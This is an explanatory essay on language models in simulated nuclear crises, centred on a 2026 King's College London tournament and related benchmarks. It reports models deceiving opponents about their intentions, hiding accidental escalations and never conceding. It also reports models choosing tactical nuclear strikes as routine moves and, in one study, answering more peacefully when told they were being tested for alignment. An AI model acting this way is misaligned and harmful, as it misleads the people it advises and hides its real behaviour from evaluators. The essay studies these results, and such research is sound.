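# AI and human decision-makers under existential threat: what wargames can and cannot show about nuclear risk

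## Wargames, escalation and the four situations being compared

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, see the results, and decide again. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers and think through possible wars. In the last few years, researchers have also used large language models as players. A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that learns from an enormous amount of text and produces text in reply; ChatGPT runs on one. In simulated nuclear crises, these models have often chosen to use nuclear weapons, which no government has done since 1945.

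People disagree about what this means. Some take it as a warning about giving AI any part in a nuclear crisis. Others answer that a model has nothing to lose, so comparing its choices with those of leaders who might die is unfair, or that games between models teach us nothing about crises between people. Much of this disagreement comes from comparisons that change two things at once, and we need a few terms to explain why.

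### What wargames are for

The US Congress's audit office, GAO, counts any representation of conflict as a wargame if its players make decisions and then have to respond to the consequences. In the kind that matters most for nuclear strategy, teams read a scenario, debate it and submit their moves. A separate control team then decides what the moves achieve and writes the next part of the scenario. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, says the 1964 Sigma games on Vietnam worked this way. Colonels, brigadier generals and civilian officials met daily for two weeks and passed recommendations up to very senior players, including the head of the Air Force and the director of the CIA. The control team decided matters such as how well bombing worked and how the American public reacted to it.

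Under one academic definition, a game without human players is not a wargame. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2021), as quoted in *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022), sets four conditions: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Schneider has since said that this definition does not match what people have historically called wargames, and her archive includes board games, video games and round-table discussions. Researchers who let models make all the players' decisions generally call their games wargames too. "AI-only game" is a convenient name for this kind.

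Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, separate games for education and training from analytical games, which are designed to answer a question. Some analytical games run once or twice to explore a new problem, while others run many times with different players to reveal patterns that a single session could not. The strictest version is an experiment. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, suggests giving some teams an AI adviser and others none, keeping the rest of the game simple, and comparing the teams' decisions.

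A game's purpose matters when people treat the game as evidence. Tecott, of the US Naval War College, points out that a designer who wants players to come away more worried about conventional war turning nuclear might make very different choices from a scholar studying how cyber attacks affect the risk of nuclear use. She adds that the people who rule on outcomes sometimes steer a game where they want it to go. A nuclear exchange in a training game may therefore result from what the game was meant to teach and reveal little about the players.

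Nuclear strategists rely on games more than most strategists do because they have little other evidence. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any, but two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie call this lack of cases the "0-n problem". Tecott generally advises using games where real-world data is scarce and avoiding them where it is easy to get, because games are expensive and their results may not carry over to other scenarios.

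### Escalation, the ladder and the nuclear threshold

Escalation is a move to a more intense or more dangerous level of conflict. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the US Air Force, adds that the move has to cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, so more violence alone is not enough. Germany escalated the First World War by introducing gas, but neither side seems to have regarded the Allies' use of gas in response as much of a further step. Escalation can also happen gradually. American submarines went from barely troubling Japanese shipping to destroying Japan's economy, though no single sinking changed the terms of the war. Escalation can also be unintended, either as a side effect of a policy or as an accident.

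The picture of escalation as a ladder comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, whose book *On Escalation* appeared in 1965. Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs, each riskier or more violent than the one below. Georgetown Security Studies Review presents it as a tool for understanding crises, not a template for them. Duck of Minerva's *The ladder of escalation* (2006) labels the bottom rung "ostensible crisis" and the top rung "spasm" war, an all-out nuclear attack that nobody is trying to control any longer. In passages from the book collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and says that no path from a small crisis to all-out war is inevitable.

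Kahn considered the line between not using nuclear weapons and using them the most important on the ladder. Strategists call it the nuclear threshold, or the firebreak. He argued that no other limit in war is as clear, as easy to define, or as well backed by custom and emotion. He also thought that two or three uses would weaken it, making uncontrolled escalation more likely after the second or third use than after the first.

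"Nuclear escalation" in a wargame can mean anything from a public statement to the destruction of a capital city, so it matters which action a writer means. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) adapted Kahn's escalation ladder into 30 options for a tournament between AI models at King's College London. Ten of the options involve nuclear weapons, but only four of those are strikes on the opponent. The other six are announcements, deployments, a demonstration blast, threats and preparations.

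Nuclear strikes are usually divided into tactical and strategic. Tactical nuclear use is a limited strike on military targets, such as an army massing near a border. Strategic nuclear war, the top rung of Payne's ladder, is a large attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Both are past Kahn's firebreak, so a player who regards tactical use as an ordinary military option has moved that line much higher up the ladder.

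There are two competing explanations for why governments have stayed below it. The first is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a loss that outweighs its gain. Deterrence works only if the opponent thinks the threat is serious, and Panda and Reddie note that states therefore exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. The second comes from Kahn, who thought that a side usually holds back from the next step more because it fears the other side will react or overreact than because of any loss from the step itself.

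The nuclear taboo is the norm that nobody may use nuclear weapons at all. Payne cites the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* treats the norm as something deeper than a calculation about retaliation. When the enemy cannot hit back, a leader has no retaliation to fear, but the taboo still gives a reason to hold off. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, both the taboo and the fear of retaliation are reasons for restraint, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which one held a leader back.

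### How a language model plays

Each turn, a program sends the model a text containing the scenario, a profile of the leader it is to play, the state of both sides' forces and a history of the moves so far. The text describes each option in words, without a number marking its place on the ladder. The model returns a choice from the list of options, with its reasons. In Payne's game, both sides choose at the same time. The program then works out who has gained ground and adds the outcome to the text for the next turn, for up to 40 turns.

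Formats vary a good deal. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier game in which eight model-run countries picked from 27 preset options over 14 simulated days. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead gave each model a situation, with no back-and-forth, and asked for one answer and a short rationale. The questions on escalation offered five possible answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. A single question can show what a model recommends at one moment but not how a crisis builds up, because no opponent responds.

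### Real stakes and described stakes

One of Payne's scenarios warns the player that defeat will bring "imprisonment or execution of your leadership". A retired general who plays this leader in a seminar room and loses will go home unharmed, whereas a real president who lost such a confrontation might be dead within a week, along with his family and much of his capital's population. The execution in the scenario is a described stake, meaning that it exists only in the text. Real stakes are consequences that the decision-maker, or people the decision-maker cares about, will actually suffer.

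Wargame players face consequences for their decisions, which wargamers often give as the reason games are better than surveys, but those consequences exist only inside the game. Tecott, who is sympathetic to the method, calls it a leap to conclude that players would think and behave like policymakers facing the destruction of cities. Human players do have a little at stake outside the game. Schneider mentions that some candid remarks in the verbatim records of the 1960s later embarrassed the people who made them. For a model, losing changes only the text of the next turn or ends the game.

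### Four situations, three of them with data

The decision-maker can be a human or a model, and the crisis can be real or a game. That gives four situations, and people move freely between them in public debate.

| | In a game (described stakes) | In a real crisis (real stakes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans decide | Data from archived games and from modern series with hundreds of players | Data from recorded crises, none of them a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states |
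| Models decide or advise | Plenty of data, most of it recent | No public data on nuclear crises |

The record of how humans have acted in real crises is long. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, counts over 450 international crises since the end of the First World War. Political scientists keep databases of crises and military disputes, and Jensen and colleagues drew on two of them to write their scenarios. A few cases are documented in extraordinary detail. According to Payne, the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 run to 43 hours. But most crises in the databases had no nuclear dimension, and historians have not settled what held leaders back in the ones that did.

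There is more evidence from human wargames than people tend to assume. Schneider's first large series had 580 players in about 115 teams over three years. She has since run one with more than 200 players and another with about 300. Records of older games are patchier. Some reports from the 1960s include a stenographer's notes of what players said, but many later ones are polished summaries written for a sponsor, and the raw material is gone.

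Models in games are comparatively easy to study. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, and no series of games with human players will come close to that number. But the number of answers settles nothing about real crises, because all of them come from models in games.

The last situation, and the one people worry about, is a real crisis in which a model plays a part. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to be used for decision support, which means informing or advising the human who decides. It might summarise intelligence or draft options. Rautenbach explains that evidence on this is hard to get because the systems are classified and much of what matters about them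 lies in the future. He points to Lavender, an Israeli AI system that produced target lists in Gaza, where a human check reportedly took as little as 20 seconds. That account relies on six unnamed officers, remains largely unverified, and concerns conventional strikes.

Now take the claim that AI is more warlike than humans. The usual support for it is that models in games use nuclear weapons and governments since 1945 have not. This compares the bottom left of the table with the top right. The player has changed from human to model, and the stakes have changed from real to described. If the rate of nuclear use differs, either change could be responsible. Write the rate for each situation by its name, and the gap splits into two parts:

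models in games − humans in real crises = (models in games − humans in games) + (humans in games − humans in real crises)

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the player while the stakes stay fixed, and the second measures the effect of changing the stakes for the same player. Suppose, hypothetically, that models use a nuclear weapon in 90% of games and human leaders do so in none of their real crises. The headline gap is then 90 points, however often humans use one in the same games, but that middle term determines how the gap divides. If humans use one in 80% of games, the change of player accounts for 10 points and the move from reality to a game accounts for 80, so "AI is more warlike" mostly describes the effect of playing a game. If humans use one in only 10% of games, the change of player accounts for 80 points and the alarm about AI looks well founded.

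This is still a little too simple. The second bracket includes more than stakes, because real crises and game scenarios also differ in other ways. Game scenarios, unlike real crises, are written to make a nuclear decision interesting. In Payne's first-strike scenario, for example, the player reads that whoever hesitates faces annihilation. The two effects also may not simply add together if models and humans react differently to the same change.

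A defence ministry would want to know how a model behaves in a real crisis, which none of the three measurable rates captures. Inferring this from games requires an assumption about what would change in reality. Very little might change, since an advisory model would still be working from text. But the difference could also be large, because the text would be messier, nobody would have written it as a test, and a frightened human would stand between the model's answer and the weapon.

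## The view that AI games are a warning: the 2026 King's College London tournament

People who treat AI-only games as a warning mostly worry about the advice AI gives to human decision-makers. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. But he adds that strategists already use models to inform their discussions, and he expects them to do so more as the models improve. According to Axios, the US military used Anthropic's Claude during its January raid on Nicolás Maduro, and xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

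If models are going to advise people in a crisis, it helps to know what they would do in one. In February 2026 Payne released the results of his tournament, which he called "sobering". The models crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game, and they mostly reasoned about it as an ordinary military step.

### How the tournament worked

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all current models at the time. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The games lasted 329 turns in total. Both sides chose on every turn, so the models made 658 choices, and they wrote about 780,000 words explaining them.

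The players lead two invented countries, which Payne modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, better technology and 16 army divisions. Its young president is cautious but worried about looking weak. State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions, and its premier is unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Each model played both sides and behaved much the same whichever leader it played.

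The tournament used seven crisis scenarios. In one, allies were watching to see whether the leader backed down. In another, the two states competed for rare minerals. Two were about a rising power challenging a declining one, with the roles swapped in the second. The other three were a suspected nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the player's government, and a standoff over a strategic territory. The alliance and rising-power games could run for up to 40 turns. The remaining four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Territory generally went to the side that chose the more forceful option, so the rules may account for some of the escalation.

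Every turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, the model judges whether its opponent's actions have matched its words, how well the opponent seems to understand it, and how reliable its own judgement has been. Because both sides move at once, it then forecasts which of the 30 options the opponent will choose and states its confidence. In the decision phase, it chooses a public signal of what it intends and a private action, which may differ from the signal. The program passes the text of each phase to the next, so the model has to write its assessment before it chooses. It must also explain how the choice fits its forecast.

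One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini used the scenario of the plot to overthrow the government and was set to end after turn 20. On turn 19, Gemini could see GPT-5.2's recent signals next to its recent actions. On turn 18, for example, GPT-5.2 had signalled a direct nuclear threat and then launched a conventional assault. Gemini noted this pattern of "say-do" gaps in its reflection, and forecast that its nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons and that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack.

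GPT-5.2 was behind on territory. It predicted that Gemini would expand its own nuclear strikes, and reasoned that a weaker reply would leave it losing with one turn left. This time it both signalled and ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, backed by a threat of strategic attack. In its private reasoning it described the strikes as controlled and limited to military targets. The game's program gives any nuclear-level choice a 5 to 15% chance of an "accident", which raises the action one to three rungs above what the player ordered, and it tells only that player that the change was unintended. An accident raised GPT-5.2's strikes three rungs, to an attack on the capital and population centres.

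Payne accepts that a model might write a plausible rationale for a choice that had some other cause. Some patterns suggest that the written reasoning did influence the choices. Claude, for instance, repeatedly wrote that it would threaten cities without striking them, and it went no further than threats. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described a losing position accurately and then did very little about it.

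### What the models did with nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games (20 of 21) and threats of strategic attack in 76% (16 of 21). The only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself. The rates for each model are lower, because a game counts towards the 95% if either side uses tactical nuclear weapons.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
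| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% (12 of 14) | 64% (9) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% (11 of 14) | 29% (4) | 7% (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% (9 of 14) | 36% (5) | 14% (2, both accidents) |

Each model has 14 appearances because a game against itself counts twice.

Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, his essay on the results, that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though they had been reminded how devastating it would be. All three models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step in escalation. Gemini wrote that crossing the nuclear threshold "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because, although it never expressed revulsion, it kept trying to confine its strikes to military targets, whereas Gemini explicitly threatened an opponent's population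 centres.

The models did have a firebreak, but it was much higher than Kahn's, between tactical use and the destruction of cities. Only one of the 658 choices was a deliberate order for strategic nuclear war, which Gemini gave on turn 4 of a first-strike game. Claude never gave that order. This offers some reassurance, but little to anyone who shares Kahn's worry about repeated use.

Eight of the 30 options are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. (Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* describes a ladder from 0 to 1,000, which leaves these eight out.) The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, about 7% of the time. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but without conceding anything. Payne finds the lack of concessions both puzzling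 and alarming, since many people assume that an AI system will default to cooperation.

Opponents also rarely de-escalated after nuclear moves. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, including announcements, deployments and threats, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. Payne's essay and Axios both give 25% as the rate after actual nuclear use, but the preprint's figure for actions at or above the tactical threshold is 18%.

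The 18% figure is based on very few cases. An appendix to the preprint lists 28 choices at that level that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them (14%). Five would make 18%, so the two figures may differ by a single case. Either way, the opponent held steady or escalated further more than 80% of the time. De-escalation followed explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") only a little more often, in 77 of 285 cases (27%).

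Payne told Axios that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. Once it was making nuclear threats, it usually did more than it had announced. By contrast, in games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so they pushed harder. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

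### The deadline effect

GPT-5.2 seemed cautious in scenarios without a deadline, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in 100% of its appearances and won 75% of its games. Its median peak escalation also rose, from deploying tactical weapons near the front to a level between threatening major cities and issuing a final warning before a strategic strike.

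These percentages come from only a few games. Tactical use rose from one appearance in six to eight in eight, and wins rose from none in four games to six in eight. The change in tactical use is large enough to take seriously even with so few games.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning fits the results. In one contest over minerals, where the loser would get nothing, it reached the final turn behind on territory. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In open-ended games there was always another turn, so it could keep putting off the decision.

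Claude's and Gemini's average positions on the ladder were almost the same with and without deadlines. Yet Claude's record fell from six wins in six open-ended games to two in six games with deadlines. Most of that drop came against GPT-5.2, which lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude but won all three with deadlines. Claude and Gemini had both come to treat GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, and they kept predicting restraint until it was too late.

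It isn't clear that the deadlines caused the change, because Payne did not play the same scenario with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in world power, while the deadline games included a suspected first strike and a threatened coup, so GPT-5.2 might have been reacting to the story. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. In early rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even though, according to the scenario text, survival depended on acting first. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but a proper test would vary only the deadline.

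The size of the change may matter more than its cause to someone checking whether a model is safe to use. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 restrained, perhaps too restrained, and would have been badly wrong about how it behaved when time was running out.

### How to read the figures

The press reported the tournament widely and often inaccurately. Some of the confusion came from King's College London's own *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The headline refers to signalling, but the opening line describes this as threatening nuclear strikes, and further down Payne says that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. Both figures come from the preprint, but they describe very different events that happen to have the same percentage. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one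 side reached the tactical threshold in 95%.

Neither of them is all-out, or strategic, nuclear war, which happened three times in the whole tournament. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. Most readers would take its title to mean that the models consistently escalated to all-out nuclear war.

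Payne counts every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on the ladder as tactical use, but two of those options, a threat against major cities and a final warning, do not involve firing a weapon. One Claude player chose the threat against cities partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". If a model jumped straight from conventional fighting to that threat, Payne's method would count it as tactical use even though no weapon had gone off. Payne says that on three occasions strategic threats came before anyone had crossed the tactical line. The number of games in which a weapon went off could therefore be a little lower than 20.

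The 95% is also a share of games, which averaged about 31 choices each, and a single choice by either side at or above the tactical threshold was enough for a game to count. The appendix reports 28 such choices but leaves out any made on a game's last turn. Even if both players had made one on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 of 658, so between 4% and 11% of individual choices were at that level. Most nuclear moves were signals, deployments and threats.

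Many readers also misunderstood the accidents, which the program inserted at random and which occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%). In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs wrongly attributes them to the models choosing actions that exceeded what their own reasoning called appropriate. The models did control how they responded to the accidents. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though players had been prompted to consider doing so, and opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression.

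Accidents also produced two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 was the attacker in both. It had ordered the multiple tactical strikes described above in one and a final warning in the other, and the program raised each order to the top of the ladder. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* says in its headline that the models launched strategic strikes three times, but later explains that two were not deliberate. Payne's own writing is not always clear about this either. Several footnotes in the preprint say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, and his essay describes GPT-5.2 suddenly annihilating Gemini on turn 19, without mentioning the accident in that passage.

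The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* mocks the coverage with its own headline, which says the study found that accidents are twice as likely as AI decisions to cause strategic nuclear war. In the tournament, accidents did cause two strategic nuclear wars and an AI decision caused one, but it is absurd to apply that ratio to the real world, because Payne set the accident rate himself and three events are too few to establish a ratio.

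The most consequential mistake is the newsletter Import AI's (2026) report that models use nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". No humans played these scenarios. Payne compares the models with the historical record, where the stakes were different as well as the players.

### From player to adviser

Payne's main inference is that AI systems may not share human intuitions about where the nuclear red lines are. He suggests possible reasons, including that models do not feel fear and that the human taboo on nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, but the practical worry is the same whichever is right. A president who asks for options expects an adviser to treat the first use of a nuclear weapon as different in kind from every lesser act. An AI adviser that treats it as just another step in escalation could list it without comment, give good strategic reasons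 for it, and never propose a concession.

The deadline effect makes this worse. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, says in Jacobs' article that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short, as it would be after a missile alert. If GPT-5.2's behaviour carried over to real crises, commanders would rely on a model most when it was most willing to escalate. They would also have the least time to notice that its advice had changed.

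James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, finds the results unsettling and warns that AI agents could amplify each other's responses, with potentially catastrophic consequences, where human decisions might be more measured. One game illustrates this well. Claude played a copy of itself, and each side judged the other highly credible. The game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Johnson also suggests that AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats look more credible. The tournament gives little support for this, since credible opponents often escalated faster and most threats failed.

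It is still a large step from playing a leader to advising one. Payne's models had to act out a leader's personality and win a contest, and nobody asked them to brief a human. Jensen and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark is closer to the advisory role because models had to recommend a course of action. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2. On the escalation questions, no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. Nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model. The model that recommended nuclear use most often, a newer Gemini, was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

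It would be tempting to set 1.9% against 95% and conclude that the tournament exaggerated the danger. But the 1.9% is a rate per answer and the 95% is a rate per game. Suppose that every choice in an average game carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others. The chance of at least one use in 31 choices would then be

1 − (1 − 0.019)^31 ≈ 45%

This is only an illustration, because real choices are not independent and the two studies also differ in their scenarios and options. But it shows why a low rate for a single recommendation is less reassuring than it sounds. A crisis involves many decisions, and a leader who rejects a nuclear option may face it again the next day.

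Payne says that his 21 games can reveal major patterns but cannot establish all of them with statistical confidence, and that seven scenarios are a small sample of the crises that might occur. Each pair of models met only six times, so no pair could have played all seven scenarios. Models are also inconsistent, so a rerun of any of Payne's games might have gone differently. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

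Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the preprint had not been peer reviewed when it came out. Payne also expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested, and they have. According to Jacobs, Payne says the study does not prove current systems are dangerous. He wants more oversight and research, which is a much weaker claim than those attributed to him in many headlines.

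Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tournament, with the same models or newer ones, although Payne wrote in February that some follow-up work was already under way. His code is public, so others could rerun it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a separate AI-only game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, confront each other over a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson conclude that we don't yet know where AI escalation comes from.

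## The view that players with nothing to lose cannot be compared with leaders

Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher, has suggested why the models were so ready to use nuclear weapons. According to Common Dreams, he told New Scientist in February 2026 that the issue may go beyond "the absence of emotion" because "AI models may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Others say more bluntly that a model has nothing to lose.

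Jacobs' article in TechSpot prints "fear" where Common Dreams has "emotion". The difference matters because leaders in a crisis feel emotions other than fear. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people judged risks to be higher and made more cautious choices, while angry people judged risks to be lower and made riskier choices. A player without any emotion lacks anger, which is a reason to lash out, as well as fear, which is a reason to hold back.

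Payne, a political psychologist (Carnegie Council, 2021), puts more weight on fear. He later summarised his book *I, Warbot* (2021) as arguing that AI lacks the body and the emotions that shape human judgement in war, "for better and for worse". In the preprint on the tournament, he says that intense fear underpinned how Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, responded to the 1962 crisis, and that the nuclear taboo may rest partly on gut reactions to images of Hiroshima. He suggests that models may not fully inherit the taboo because they reason about nuclear war abstractly. He offers this only as one plausible reading, and adds that some emotional biases may be embedded in language, and models could pick them up from there.

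### The argument in four steps

Neither Zhao nor Payne sets the argument out formally. A strong version would go like this:

1. Leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons because of real stakes: they, and people they care about, could die.
2. A model playing a leader in a game has no real stakes.
3. So the model lacks what holds leaders back.
4. So its choices in the game do not show what a human leader would do in a real crisis.

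This view implies only that games between models are poor evidence about people, and leaves open whether the models are dangerous. It also applies to peaceful results. If a model's nuclear strikes are not evidence about leaders because the model had nothing to lose, then neither is the low rate of nuclear recommendations that Jensen and colleagues found.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, and Payne himself gives a reason to doubt it. We have only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. The norm against using them may be fragile, and leaders may not yet have faced enough pressure to break it. If leaders avoided nuclear war more through luck than restraint, the models may not be missing anything. Fear of retaliation also cannot easily explain why the United States used no more atomic bombs in war between 1945 and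 1949, when no other country had any.

Someone could weaken the first step by claiming only that real stakes were one of several reasons for restraint. The weaker conclusion would be that games between models probably exaggerate how readily a leader would use nuclear weapons, which is still worth knowing and much easier to defend.

High stakes can also push a leader towards war, so giving a player more to lose will not always make it more careful. A leader has reason to hold back when the danger comes from fighting, but one who expects to be executed after a defeat may gamble on a strike. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in one game with a deadline, where it called a nuclear escalation "rational under existential stakes".

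The second step is equally true of humans in a wargame, so anyone who dismisses AI-only games because the players are safe seems bound to dismiss human wargames as well.

The best answer to this view is that human players bring institutional knowledge, professional beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers and cultures, as Panda and Reddie describe. A general, for example, knows from experience what losing is like. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of military decisions by language models, quotes the view that empathy in a wargame comes from "being made to feel the weight of decision-making" in a realistic setting. If a game can make a human feel that weight but not a model, human players can still be compared with leaders. But the argument then depends on what players have experienced and can feel, rather than on whether the outcome would hurt them.

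### What "nothing to lose" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they predict different things.

The simplest version of this view is that any player, model or human, becomes reckless when they will not suffer the outcome. If so, humans should escalate about as often as models do in the same game, because they are just as safe. Describing the casualties in more detail should change little, because it does not put the player in any more danger.

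Payne's suggestion is about fear, which people can feel even when they have nothing at stake, as in a cinema. If a lack of fear explains the escalation, human players should hold back more than models, at least in games vivid enough to frighten them. Models should also do worst where restraint depends on dread, and better where calculation is enough. Calculation is enough to rule out all-out nuclear war, because both sides would lose almost everything, but a limited strike on an army near a border might look as though it would work. This fits the tournament, where the models drew their line between tactical use and the destruction of cities. But Payne notes that Cold War writing, much of which treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, could have produced the same pattern.

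Zhao's remark is closest to a claim about how the model represents the outcome and how much that affects its choice. A model might write fluently about ten million deaths and then choose much as it would for ten thousand. If this is the problem, a fuller description of the consequences or better training might restrain it.

Fluent writing alone doesn't show whether a model grasps the stakes. In a passage that Payne quotes, Gemini warned an opponent that "we either win together or perish together", yet the models' reasoning showed little horror. That doesn't mean they gave the deaths little weight, because someone could weigh ten million deaths heavily and still write about them drily, as many nuclear strategists have.

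| What the model lacks | Human players in the same game should... | A fuller description of the deaths should... | In a real crisis, the same model... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to the outcome | escalate about as often as models | make little difference | would still be safe |
| Fear | hold back more, if the game frightens them | restrain humans more than models | would still feel no fear |
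| A grasp of how bad the outcome is | hold back more | restrain the model too | might do better or worse, depending on what its text conveys |

### Two opposite uses of the same argument

Even if all four steps are correct, the argument's conclusion is about what humans would do, so it supports neither of two claims about what a model would do in a real crisis. One is that the tournament is nothing to worry about, because the models were only playing. The other is that it is worse than it looks, because a model advising a real president would also have nothing to lose.

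Anyone who dismisses the results has to assume that the model would behave differently in a real crisis. That's plausible for a human player, whose own life would be at risk in a real war. But a model would only be moving from one text to another, and would be no more exposed or frightened than before. Being worried by the results means assuming that the model would act much as it did in the game. The premises about human restraint don't help anyone choose between these assumptions.

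Models may look more peaceful in a safety test they recognise than they would in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when Chupilkin added a sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This is some evidence against the objection that models can tell a game from reality and would take more care in a real crisis. However, the added sentence stated the purpose of the test, and a model given only hints that it was in a wargame might respond differently.

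A better defence is that a human will still make the decision, and a president who fears nuclear war can reject a plan from an adviser that does not. This is a real safeguard, but only if the president notices that the adviser lacks this fear. Kennedy could assume in 1962 that his advisers shared his reasons for caution, because they worked in a city that a nuclear war would probably have destroyed, but a president could not assume this about a model.

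Some people count the lack of emotion as a benefit. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* lists the ability to generate ideas "without human bias or emotion" among the attractions of models. Lerner and Keltner's findings about anger give this hope some support, since an adviser that never feels humiliated might talk a furious leader out of a strike. Whether this outweighs the loss of fear depends on which emotion is driving the leader at the time.

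The worry is greater if a model makes decisions for the opponent. TechSpot suggests that players with no experience of loss or survival could undermine mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that leaders who fear extinction will not strike first. Deterrence does require an opponent that avoids its own destruction, but the reason need not be fear.

### Whether a player must suffer an outcome to avoid it

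The main reply to the argument from stakes is that a player's behavior depends on how it represents an outcome and how much weight it gives that outcome, whether or not the player itself would suffer. A chess program feels no fear and nothing happens to it after checkmate, but it guards its king better than any human because its programmers built it to count checkmate as the worst result.

People behave this way too. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade gives up his life for an outcome he will never see. Officials constantly make decisions whose consequences fall on others. A minister who closes a hospital will probably never need it, and a judge does not serve the sentences he hands down. Some officials are careless with other people's lives, but many are not, and what they personally stand to lose doesn't explain the difference.

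Some experimental evidence also supports this view. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of an invented contest over a resource. Each model advised Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and win the game at once, and the opponent could not retaliate. In the instructions, Touchent told each model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but never mentioned civilians or ethics.

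Claude Opus 4.6, answering in English, never launched in 60 runs in which Alpha was level or ahead, even though a player with nothing to lose has every reason to launch here. It launched in 90% of runs when Alpha would otherwise lose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much more readily, but only in some languages. When Alpha was winning comfortably, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, language made little difference.

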